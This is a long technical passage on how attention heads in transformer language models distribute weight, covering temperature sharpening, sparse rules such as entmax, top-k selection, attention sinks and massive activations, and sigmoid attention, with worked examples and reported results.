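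The sharpening does not seem to reduce quality. Nakanishi's models reached a training loss about 0.008 lower than the standard transformer's, and they kept a low loss on texts up to about ten times as long as those in training. The long-text comparison is harder to interpret because Nakanishi also changed a position-encoding setting by a factor of 50 without retraining. The standard model then got worse even on short texts, so part of its disadvantage may come from that change. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, compared attention rules at 1,024 tokens and found only slight differences, with Scalable-Softmax performing best.

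The correction in the retrieval experiment instead measures the entropy of a head's weights and lowers the temperature when the entropy is high. It needed no retraining there, but it was harder to apply to Gemma 2B on a benchmark of thirty algorithms. Numbers in that benchmark often span several tokens, so forcing a head to focus on one token is a mistake. Applying the correction during fine-tuning as well improved the model on nearly all thirty algorithms.

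Neither method excludes anything, so a change to any token still changes the output, if only far down the decimal places.

### Imitating a hard choice

In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Strobl and colleagues worked out when softmax can imitate a head that gives all its weight to the top-scoring token, or shares it equally among tokens tied for the top. Unlike the hard attention in the captioning model, this kind involves no random draw. Suppose the top score among n tokens leads every other by at least γ. At temperature T, each other token has at most exp(−γ/T) times the top token's weight, so together they have less than n × exp(−γ/T) times as much. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 0.1, a temperature of 0.01 keeps the other tokens' total weight below 0.05.

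Errors are harder to control across several layers, because each layer's errors feed into the next. The theorem covers any hard-attention transformer whose top scores exceed the rest by at least γ. A softmax transformer with the same parameters can closely approximate its output at a temperature not far below γ, though the bound has a hidden factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Some adjustment like this lower temperature is unavoidable. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that in a softmax transformer with fixed parameters, bounded position encodings and sufficiently smooth operations, changing one of n input tokens changes any output by an amount that shrinks as 1/n.

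The feed-forward layer after a head can even make the imitation exact. When the head's output stands for true or false, this layer can turn anything below 1/4 into 0 and anything above 3/4 into 1. If the lower-scoring items shift the head's output by less than 1/4, this rounding removes their influence completely, although softmax gave each of them some weight. The head and the layer after it can therefore select together, even where the head alone only blends. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

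Very low temperatures also make training harder. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, below a temperature T of about 0.1, the sensitivity of the attention weights to small changes in the scores grew roughly as 1/T. They advise against going that low.

### What GPT-2's heads can separate

In their main experiments, Mudarisov and colleagues measure how well heads separate the tokens they favour from the rest. They use the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the text of *War and Peace*. For each of the model's 144 heads, they count the N tokens with the largest weights as selected, multiply each selected token's embedding by its weight, and add up the results. Separation is the total distance between this sum and the weighted embeddings of all the unselected tokens.

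With N fixed at 5, separation grew in proportion to the length of the text, up to 1,024 tokens. That growth is unsurprising, because the measure adds one distance for every unselected token and a longer text has more of them. With the length fixed at 1,024, separation levelled off once N passed 20. The comparison with chance is more informative. Once N reached about 6% of the text, roughly 60 tokens in 1,024, the measured separation was no longer statistically distinguishable from the theoretical prediction for N tokens drawn at random.

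Under a second measure, a selected token is distinguishable if its weighted embedding is closer to the sum than any unselected token's is. The share of selected tokens that were distinguishable fell as N rose to about 16, then stayed between 70% and 85%. Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that attention is selective but has limited capacity, and works well only while the selected tokens are a small fraction of the text.

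That conclusion is plausible, but the measures support it only loosely. The researchers choose N, so even a head that spreads its weight evenly counts as selecting N tokens. When N is 1, the sum is just the selected token's own weighted embedding, so that token is always distinguishable and the share has to start at 100%. The measures also use embeddings, whereas a head averages value vectors, and two tokens with distant embeddings may have similar value vectors.

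The available measurements show roughly where trained heads put their weight, but not how often a head puts nearly all of it on one token, which would be more direct evidence. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (dos Santos, 2026) reports that language models put most of their attention on a small fraction of the text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) breaks down where the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, put the weight that doesn't go to sinks. About 7% goes to the current token itself, 8% to the one before it and 18% to the seven before that. Tokens more than 64 places back that carry content get another 18%. Because these figures are averages over all heads, they could come equally well from sharp heads with different targets or from blurred heads.

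### Rules that give a weight of exactly zero

Sparsemax belongs to a family of rules called entmax, which has a setting α that controls how readily a token drops out. With sⱼ for the score of token j, its weight is

aⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to one. Sparsemax is the case α = 2, and softmax is the limit as α approaches 1. At α = 1.5, the rule halves each score, subtracts τ, replaces negative results with zero and squares the rest. The example's scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0 after halving. If "The" drops out, (1 − τ)² + (0.5 − τ)² must equal 1, so τ is 0.089. That is above 0, so "The" does drop out, and "cat" and "sat" get 0.831 and 0.169.

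| Rule | cat | sat | The | "cat" after adding 1,000 tokens that score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.007 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.831 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves the last column's result in general. Under entmax, unlike under softmax, adding a token with a low enough score does not change any existing weight.

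The value vector of "The" contributes nothing to the head's output at "sat", and the token's score can change without affecting that output as long as it stays below the threshold. The token can still have an influence by other routes, because another head may attend to it, or an earlier layer may already have copied information from it into the vector of "cat". Every rule that works within a single head leaves such routes open.

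Entmax can also exclude too many tokens. If the scores vary at random, their range widens as the text grows, and entmax with fixed settings then drops relevant tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how its temperature should change with length. Their version reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of only 64 tokens. In language modelling, it kept its quality on short texts and retrieved information more accurately than softmax at eight times the training length. They tested the learned scaling on a model with 120 million parameters, far smaller than current ones.

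Exact zeros hinder training, because a token with zero weight gets no signal that could raise its weight again. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the exponential with a function that turns negative scores into zero made their models worse, and they attribute this to the missing signal. Their own design first divides by the total, then sets weights below the average to zero (except at the first three positions in a text), raises the remaining weights to a power and divides by the total again. With a GPT-2-sized model, the loss stayed almost constant up to 16 times the training length.

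In this design, a token with zero weight can still affect the output. Its score enters the first division, so raising that score lowers every other token's weight, and the tokens nearest the average lose a larger share of their remaining weight. This lets zero-weight tokens keep receiving a training signal, but it also means they aren't fully excluded.

### Keeping only the top k

Commercial models that leave tokens out mostly do it to save computation. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the attention heads run the full attention computation only on the highest-scoring ones. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the general method, top-k selection. For each query, the model keeps the k tokens with the highest indexer scores and sets the attention scores of all the others to minus infinity before softmax, just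 as the causal mask does for later tokens.

A token outside the top k has a weight of exactly zero, and neither its key nor its value contributes to the head's output. The competition is also stricter than in softmax, because there are only k places and one token can get in only if another drops out. Only the order of the scores matters at this step, so a tiny lead is enough. Softmax then divides the weight among the k selected tokens, however long the text is. With k at 2,000, a token needs a score of 9.8 to hold 0.9 of the weight, whether the text has ten thousand tokens or ten million. But the rule must still select k tokens even when nothing in the text is relevant.

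Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports that DeepSeek says the loss in quality is small, and that the savings allowed the company to roughly halve its prices. The article also describes a rival design from the company Subquadratic, whose chief technology officer objects that DeepSeek's indexer must still score the whole text for every query. The data firm Appen tested Subquadratic's model and reported near-perfect retrieval at six and twelve million tokens. A model can evidently find one item among millions even when its scores are confined to a fixed range, if something removes most of the competitors first.

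### Sorting tokens into two memories

*Not Every Token Deserves Softmax* (Gu, December 2026) proposes Ark, an architecture that combines the two usual ways of storing a text. A standard transformer keeps the key and value of every token in a cache, which grows with the text. Linear attention compresses the past into a state of fixed size, which saves memory but makes exact recall harder. In Ark, a learned router sends each token to either the cache or the fixed-size state, never both, so no token is excluded. It chooses separately in every layer and for every group of heads that shares a cache.

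The routing is all-or-nothing, but every query reads both memories, so a token left out of the cache can still affect the output as part of a compressed mixture. Models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters performed about as well as standard transformers while storing about 90% less. Performing this well with so few tokens in the cache suggests that most tokens don't need softmax's sharp comparison.

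Which tokens a model drops may matter less than the effort spent on choosing them suggests. Several methods save memory by scoring cached tokens and deleting those that seem least useful. *Random Attention* (Wang, 2026) keeps the user's prompt and deletes other tokens at random, and it matched the best scoring method across four models and six reasoning tasks. A model that reasons at length keeps restating the information it needs, and each head has its own copy of the text, so enough copies survive. The prompt is not duplicated in this way, and most of the difference between scoring methods came from whether they happened to keep it. Careful selection therefore matters most when the needed information appears only once, as in the retrieval task.

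Selection can also happen outside the attention heads. dos Santos prompts a model to write, as part of its reasoning, whether it needs the whole text, one region or only its own recent output. The software then skips the rest of the cache. Unlike a head's weights, these declarations are sampled text, so the model commits to one region and cannot attend to tokens elsewhere until it writes a new declaration. On 15 long-text tasks, this reduced the number of tokens that two open models attended to by 52% and 31%. Their accuracy fell by 1.27 and 2.75 percentage points, and the loss was smaller in larger models.

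## Attention to delimiters in BERT and to first tokens in Llama 2

An attention head can put nearly all its weight on one token even when that token is irrelevant to the text. Researchers documented this in 2019, soon after large pretrained transformers appeared, and by 2023 had found that some models can't work without this behaviour.

### Separators in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes a whole passage at once, without a causal mask, and was trained mainly to fill in hidden words. Its input has a classification token at the start and a separator token after each of two segments. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through the model's 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. Evenly spread attention would have given the two separators about 1/64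 of the total. Attention favoured the classification token in early layers, and full stops and commas in the last layers.

When processing a separator, heads put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves. This suggests that separators don't collect a summary of their segment for other heads to use, since heads building such a summary should attend widely across the segment.

Clark and colleagues speculated instead that attention to separators is a no-op, which a head uses when its function doesn't apply. The behaviour of one head in layer 8 suggested this explanation. When the head processes the direct object of a verb, the word it attends to most, excluding special tokens, is the correct verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the word two places back. When the current word isn't a noun, the head mostly attends to a separator.

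They tested this by measuring the gradient, which is how much the model's error would change if one attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, the gradient for separators was very small, so attending to them more or less seemed to make little difference.

However, the test varies one attention weight while holding the others fixed, which a softmax head cannot do. If a separator loses weight, the words gain it, and the separator's gradient doesn't measure what those words would add to the output.

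### Weight times length

The gradient for a token's attention weight is the dot product of its value vector with the gradient at the head's output, so short value vectors would explain why the weight's gradient was so small for separators. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured those lengths in BERT on 992 passages of the same kind. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, after applying the output matrix to that vector. By this measure, separators and punctuation generally contributed little, despite their large weights.

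Weight and length also tended to offset each other. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the vector always gets shorter as the weight rises:

| Token | Correlation of weight with vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) spells out why this amounts to a no-op. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so a head's output can be no longer than

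a₁‖v₁‖ + a₂‖v₂‖ + … + aₙ‖vₙ‖

where ‖vⱼ‖ is the value norm of token j. Suppose a separator with a value of length 0.1 gets 0.9 of the weight, and words with values of length 1 share the rest. The output's length is then at most 0.19, whereas it could reach 1 if all the weight went to words.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared attention weight and value-vector length with word frequency. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75, but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. So BERT reduces the influence of common, uninformative words mainly through their value vectors, which take no part in the softmax competition. This makes it harder to treat a head's attention weights as its evaluation of words.

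### The first token in GPT-2 and Llama 2

In GPT-2, which has a causal mask, the first token in the text gets the most attention. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) describes this as a null pattern, which seems to appear when the text lacks the property a head responds to, and suggests giving models a dedicated null position. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that, on Wikipedia sentences, an average of 57% of the attention in the smallest GPT-2 went to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%. They considered this attention uninformative and excluded it from their analysis.

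Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered how much some models depend on the first tokens. They wanted chatbots to handle conversations of unlimited length without running out of memory. A simple method is a sliding cache, which keeps the keys and values of the most recent tokens and drops the rest. They tried this on a book of 65,000 tokens with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 5 corresponds to five equally likely candidates.

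| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Dropping the first tokens ruined the predictions, and keeping four of them fixed the problem. What these tokens meant hardly mattered, since line breaks in the same places worked nearly as well. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks.

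The causal mask gives another reason to doubt that the first token matters for its content. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors hold no information about the rest of the text. Keeping the first tokens in the cache restored the model's ability to use recent text, but not its memory of text the cache had dropped. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, a Llama 2 model answered 75.3% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back.

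Xiao and colleagues think that first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so this can't be the whole explanation there. Clark and colleagues point out that BERT's special tokens are always present and never masked, which would make them similarly dependable as sinks. Llama 2 also keeps working with a slower method that recomputes all the keys and values from the recent tokens at every step. Presumably the first of those recent tokens then becomes the sink.

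The damage from losing the first tokens varied greatly between models:

| Model | None of the first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Pythia and Falcon got clearly worse but didn't collapse, so the dramatic Llama 2 result isn't typical of all transformers.

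Llama 2 needed several first tokens, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to how its training data was prepared. Its developers added the start marker before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. To test this explanation, Xiao and colleagues trained small models of 160 million parameters, one with a special learned token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the special token to reach a perplexity of 18.01, while an ordinary one needed two first tokens to reach 18.05. But when the special token was removed from the cache, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without its first tokens. Training with a dedicated sink evidently made the model more dependent on having one. Some later models have built-in learned sinks.

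### What deleting a sink does to the other weights

Suppose we add a sink with a score of 5 to the earlier example, in which "cat", "sat" and "The" scored 2, 1 and 0. The exponential of its score is 148.4, which raises the softmax denominator from 11.1 to 159.5.

| Token | Weight with the sink | Weight after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.930 | – |
| cat | 0.046 | 0.665 |
| sat | 0.017 | 0.245 |
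| The | 0.006 | 0.090 |

Deleting the sink multiplies every other weight by 14.4. In general, deleting a token with weight a multiplies the others by 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when a is 0.5 and 10 when a is 0.9. Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the first token often got more than half of the attention in texts of 4,096 tokens, except in the first two layers.

Deleting the sink leaves the ratios between the remaining weights unchanged, as Luce's axiom requires. In the first layer, before the deletion has had any other effect, it changes only how much the head adds to the residual stream. If the sink's value vector has length zero and its attention weight is a, the head's output with the sink is 1 − a times its output without it, so deletion makes the output 14.4 times as long. Later layers then compute their queries and keys from vectors unlike any that occurred in training. This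 also resolves the apparent conflict with the gradient test, because a sink's own contribution to the output can be negligible even when its term in the softmax denominator is essential.

A sink can preserve information about the overall level of the scores, which the division otherwise discards. If the three words' scores rise to 7, 6 and 5 while the sink's stays at 5, the words' combined share rises from 7% to 92%. Without the sink, their weights wouldn't change. The head can therefore respond strongly to good matches and weakly to poor ones, as if it were comparing the words with the option of choosing none of them. This works only if the sink's score doesn't rise along with the others, and in a real head that score also depends on the query.

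Real sinks have value vectors that are short, but not zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as the median one in the same head. At 20%, the sink in the example would contribute a vector of length 0.19 and the three words together at most 0.07, so the output would be small and come mostly from the sink.

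That fits another interpretation in the survey by Su and colleagues, in which sinks act as a built-in bias. Sinks add nearly the same vector at every position, whatever the text, and later layers can learn to compensate for a constant. Deleting the sink would then do damage both by removing that constant and by increasing the attention weights on the other tokens. The perplexities alone don't distinguish these two effects.

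The direction of a sink's value matters as well as its length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much each token's weighted value contributes in the direction of the final output. They find that sink values tend to point against those of other tokens, and so suppress weak signals as well as absorbing spare weight. In one dimension, for example, a word with weight 0.1 and value 2 contributes 0.2, while a sink with weight 0.9 and value −0.1 contributes −0.09, which cancels almost half of the word's contribution. The cancellation may often be milder, because *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* finds that sink values point only slightly away from the others.

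### Reading weights as preferences

In Llama 2, line breaks worked nearly as well as the original first tokens, so the token with the most weight can be the one whose content matters least. A large weight therefore need not reflect a strong preference, even though under Luce's ratio rule a sink with a score of 5 would be 20 times as attractive as "cat" with a score of 2.

A defender of the choice reading can say that the preference is for doing little, and that attending to the sink is a way to do that. This is a reasonable reply, and it fits the BERT head that attends to separators when it has no direct object to process. But it gives up the idea that attention weights alone can be read as preferences, because identifying which tokens add little to the output also requires the value vectors. The evidence in these early studies was also indirect, since none of them changed a sink's value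 to see what would happen, as later experiments on image models did.

A related dispute began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention step on top. In one negative film review, the trained attention weights highlighted the word "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. They argued that attention weights therefore don't identify the words responsible for a prediction.

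Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train whole models to make similar predictions with different weights, but these weights couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's. They also supplied fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, where a perfect accuracy score was 1, this network scored 0.905 with the original trained weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. So trained weights carry information about which words are useful, even if other weights could lead to the same prediction.

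This reply helps the selection view, because it suggests that training makes the weights track something about the words. But reading weights as preferences also requires that a larger weight mean a more important token, and the reply doesn't show that. The networks in this dispute weren't transformers, and their weights may be misleading for a reason other than attention sinks. Jain and Wallace suspect that each position's vector already includes information from the surrounding words, so it matters less which position gets the weight.

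Later work has mostly sided with the critics on the narrower question of whether attention weights show importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends methods designed to measure each input's effect on the prediction, although the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the wider debate as unlikely to end soon. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by several measures, then set the highest-ranked tokens' values to zero. Raw attention weight was the worst measure for identifying the tokens that predictions depended on, and multiplying it by value length improved it. The test excluded sinks, so the mismatch between weight and importance also occurs for ordinary words.

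Su and colleagues, who reviewed more than 200 studies, define a token as a sink only if it receives a large attention weight but carries little information. They also confirm that small values at sinks recur in BERT, Llama and image models, but note that nobody has yet explained how training shrinks those values.

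## Language models trained with and without normalised weights

Removing the first token from a trained model's cache shows only that the model has come to depend on it. A model trained with attention weights that don't have to add up to one might never develop a sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by training small language models from scratch, some with normalised weights and some without. If the competition between tokens is only an arithmetic effect of normalisation, the models trained without normalisation should have no sinks and predict text about as well as the others.

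### Removing the division

The models followed the design of Llama 2, with ten layers of eight heads and about 60 million parameters, and each was trained on 5 billion tokens. To count sinks, Gu and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 64 tokens through a model and averaged, for each head, the weight that all 64 positions gave to the first token. A head counts as a sink head if this average exceeds 0.3. A head that always spread its weight evenly would average 0.074. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to set the threshold, but most heads in large models exceed it, with 92% doing so in Llama-2-7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B.

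Deleting the denominator from softmax doesn't work well, because exponentials can grow without limit. Gu and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, "cat" gets a weight of 0.881, "sat" gets 0.731 and "The" gets 0.5. If the score of "The" rises to 2, its weight rises to 0.881 and the other two weights stay the same.

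This swap changes both the function and the division, so they also trained a model that divides the sigmoid weights by their total.

| Attention rule | Do the weights add up to one? | Sink heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid divided by its total | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The two sigmoid models differ only in the division, which raised the number of sink heads from less than one to about 24 out of 80 and barely affected the loss. This is strong evidence that the division causes sinks, at least in models of this size. Another function, which equals the exponential for negative scores and rises linearly for positive ones, gave 0.80% sink heads and a loss of 3.69 without the division, but the model failed to train with the division.

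At one billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid reduced sink heads from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. Sigmoid therefore did slightly better in the small models and slightly worse in the large ones. Neither difference is strong evidence of which rule is better, because a change of 0.03 in the loss alters perplexity by only about 3%, and doubling the learning rate of the small softmax model lowered its loss by the same amount.

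The threshold of 0.3 is meant for weights that add up to one. For the undivided models, Gu and colleagues therefore divide each weight by the total afterwards, only for measurement. In the example, this gives "cat" a share of 0.417. The shares show how a head distributes its weight, but not its total weight. If all three scores fall by 7, the sigmoid weights add up to 0.010 instead of 2.112, yet "cat" has a share of 0.664. The measure could therefore count a head as a sink head even though its weights are all close to zero, but this would inflate the number of sinks in the sigmoid models, which is already tiny. The measure could also miss a sink, because no sigmoid weight can exceed 1 and many smaller weights can together outweigh it. However, the divided sigmoid model had the same limit before division, and it had plenty of sinks.

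The fall from 2.112 to 0.010 also shows that a sigmoid head can give every token almost no weight when none matches well. In a softmax head, lowering every score by 7 leaves the weights unchanged.

### A key with no value

Gu and colleagues next gave softmax heads an easier way to take nothing. They added a learned key to each head that belongs to no token, and fixed its value vector at zero. With s* for the score of the query against this extra key, the weight of token j becomes

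aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s*) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The extra key takes a share of the weight but adds nothing to the output. If s* were always zero, this would be softmax with one added to the denominator. In the trained model, 73.34% of heads gave the extra key more than 0.3 of their weight on average, and no head had a sink on the first token. Adding a learned value vector to the output without a key made little difference, since 17.53% of heads still had a sink on the first token. The heads evidently needed a place to put weight, but that place didn't have to hold any information.

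Four times as many heads used the extra key as used the first token in the ordinary model, but the loss fell only from 3.73 to 3.72. Either most of those heads gained little from the extra key, or the ordinary model did nearly as well by other means.

The researchers then replaced the zero value with fixed vectors of increasing length, all pointing along the same coordinate.

| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
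|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 3.71 |

A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on a value of length 20 adds a vector of length 18 to its output, whatever the text is about. The model can't shorten that vector, but training gave the first token a short value and a key that attracts weight.

The early studies of BERT and Llama 2 lacked this kind of test. Its result supports the reply that heads "prefer" sinks because sinks do little. A softmax head calculates its weights without using the values, so the preference must come from training, which adjusts the keys and queries according to how the values affect the predictions.

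### Massive activations

The first token's vector in the residual stream is also unusual. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few of its entries are enormous. They called these massive activations, roughly defined as entries larger than both 100 and about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence met this definition. They were always in the same two places in the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

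Setting those four entries to zero in the layer where they first appear reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead did no harm. The model therefore needs these entries, but they carry almost no information about the text, much like the sinks themselves.

Layer normalisation explains how very large entries in a token's vector help to create sinks. In a model with 4,096 entries per vector, it rescales every vector to a length of 64 before each attention layer (leaving aside a learned scale). Suppose two entries are 2,600 and −1,500 and the rest are about 0.2. After rescaling, the two large entries are about 55 and −32, and the rest are about 0.004. The small entries now have almost no effect, so the token has nearly the same key in every text. A head can then learn queries that point towards that key. In Llama 3 8B,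 Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key was shorter than other keys but pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, which was enough to give it high scores.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to one or two early feed-forward layers, which greatly amplify vectors pointing in one direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention changes its vector in the same way in every text and reliably turns it towards that direction. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, at least 98% of tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to a single entry of the vector entering the feed-forward layer.

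Models can form sinks without the massive activations that can appear to cause them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The standard design had activations as large as 3,818 and sinks in 46.0% of heads. Replacing layer normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately reduced the largest activation to 153 but raised the share of heads with sinks to 61.0%. Perplexity was practically the same.

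Massive activations seem to depend on the need for a sink, rather than the reverse. Gu and colleagues found no massive activations in their models with unnormalised sigmoid attention, or in the softmax models with an extra key, where that key served as the sink. A model seems to develop massive activations when it has to turn an ordinary token into a sink.

Su and colleagues describe an older explanation in which such outliers grow because softmax weights never reach zero. When a head needs to ignore every word, training keeps widening the gap between the sink's score and the others, which keeps pushing the activations up. But sigmoid weights never reach zero either, so this explanation also depends on normalisation.

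### What else a sink needs

Softmax normalisation alone is not enough to produce sinks. Gu and colleagues found that softmax models trained repeatedly on only 50 or 100 million tokens had sinks in fewer than 1% of heads. With the full 5 billion tokens, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then became more common.

The training data also affects where sinks form, so a sink doesn't have to be the first token. When the researchers put the same token in second place in every training text, 69% of heads had a sink there and none had one on the first token. Putting it in third place moved the sink to third place. When they replaced the first two tokens of every text with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second token.

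Sinks can also disappear in a trained model. If a text consists of one token repeated 64 times, the share of sink heads falls to zero in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. These models use position only when comparing queries with keys, so every copy has the same vector in the residual stream, and all have massive activations. The attention weight is split among the copies, much as the commuters were split between the red and blue buses. GPT-2 XL adds a learned position vector to each token, so the first copy still differs from the others, and 62% of heads keep a sink there. Swapping the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens moved the sink to the fifth.

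Attention sinks also depend on which predictions count during training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares softmax models that differ only in this respect. The first token got 31.6% of the attention when every position counted and 4.9% when only the answer to a final question counted, while recall was about the same (32.0% and 33.3%). Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise found that ignoring errors in the first 1,024 positions reduced the share of sink heads from 46.0% to 13.0% without changing perplexity. They conclude that sinks mostly help heads concentrate on nearby words when the context is short.

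These results fit the idea that an attention sink lets a head do nothing. A model trained to predict at every position will often run heads where they have nothing to add, whereas a model trained only on the final answer has far fewer such positions. Normalisation forces a head to put its weight somewhere, but whether the head needs a place for unwanted weight depends on what the model is trained to do.

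One of Gu and colleagues' models had sinks in only 0.19% of heads, with a loss of 3.85, even though it divided its weights. In that model, a small network processes the queries and keys before they are matched, and the resulting weights can be negative. The model divides them by the absolute value of their total, or by 1 if that is larger. A head can therefore make its weights small, or let positive and negative ones cancel out, so it has no fixed total to distribute. This exception helps to show that sinks depend on the requirement that the weights be non-negative and add up to one.

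Even that requirement doesn't make sinks inevitable. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks became much weaker in a 152-million-parameter softmax model when each head's output was rescaled to a standard length. The paper attributes sinks to a difference in variance between tokens. A simpler explanation may also work. If a head's output always has the same length, putting weight on a token with a short value vector no longer keeps the output small.

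### Sigmoid attention at seven billion parameters

In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues at Apple (2024) found that the main problem with sigmoid attention arises at the start of training, when scores are close to zero. Each sigmoid weight is then about 0.5, so the weights over 4,096 tokens add up to about 2,048 instead of 1, and the outputs are far too large.

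Their remedy subtracts log n from every score, where n is the length of the text. A little algebra turns the weight into

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + n)

This is the softmax formula with the constant n in place of the sum of the other tokens' exponentials. With 4,096 tokens, if every other token scores zero, a token needs a score of about 10.5 under both rules to get a weight of 0.9. But the sigmoid rule allows several tokens to have a weight of 0.9 at once.

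The researchers trained pairs of language models with the same recipe and compared their average scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language.

| Parameters | Tokens of context | Extra rescaling of the output | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | No | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | No | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 49.4% | 50.2% |
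| 7 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Sigmoid attention matched softmax at the shorter sequence length but was slightly unstable at the longer one. Adding a layer that rescales the attention output to a standard length removed the instability. That layer slightly weakens the case against competition, because when the output's length is fixed, a larger contribution from one token leaves less room for the others. Some competition therefore returns after the weighted sum. This makes the 2,048-token pair the cleaner comparison, although its models are smaller.

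Softmax also adapts to the length of a text without any adjustment. In a speech-recognition test, one sigmoid model added a single learned number, initially −10, to its scores instead of subtracting log n. It did as well as softmax on short recordings. On talks longer than 30 seconds, it got 21.8% of words wrong, compared with 9.5% for softmax and 8.6% for the sigmoid version that subtracts log n.

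### How the division changes training

For fixed scores, the division only rescales a head's output, as the arithmetic view holds. But the division has a larger effect during training, when the scores change. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a simplified head whose scores and value vectors can all change freely, and whose task is to push its output as far as possible in a target direction.

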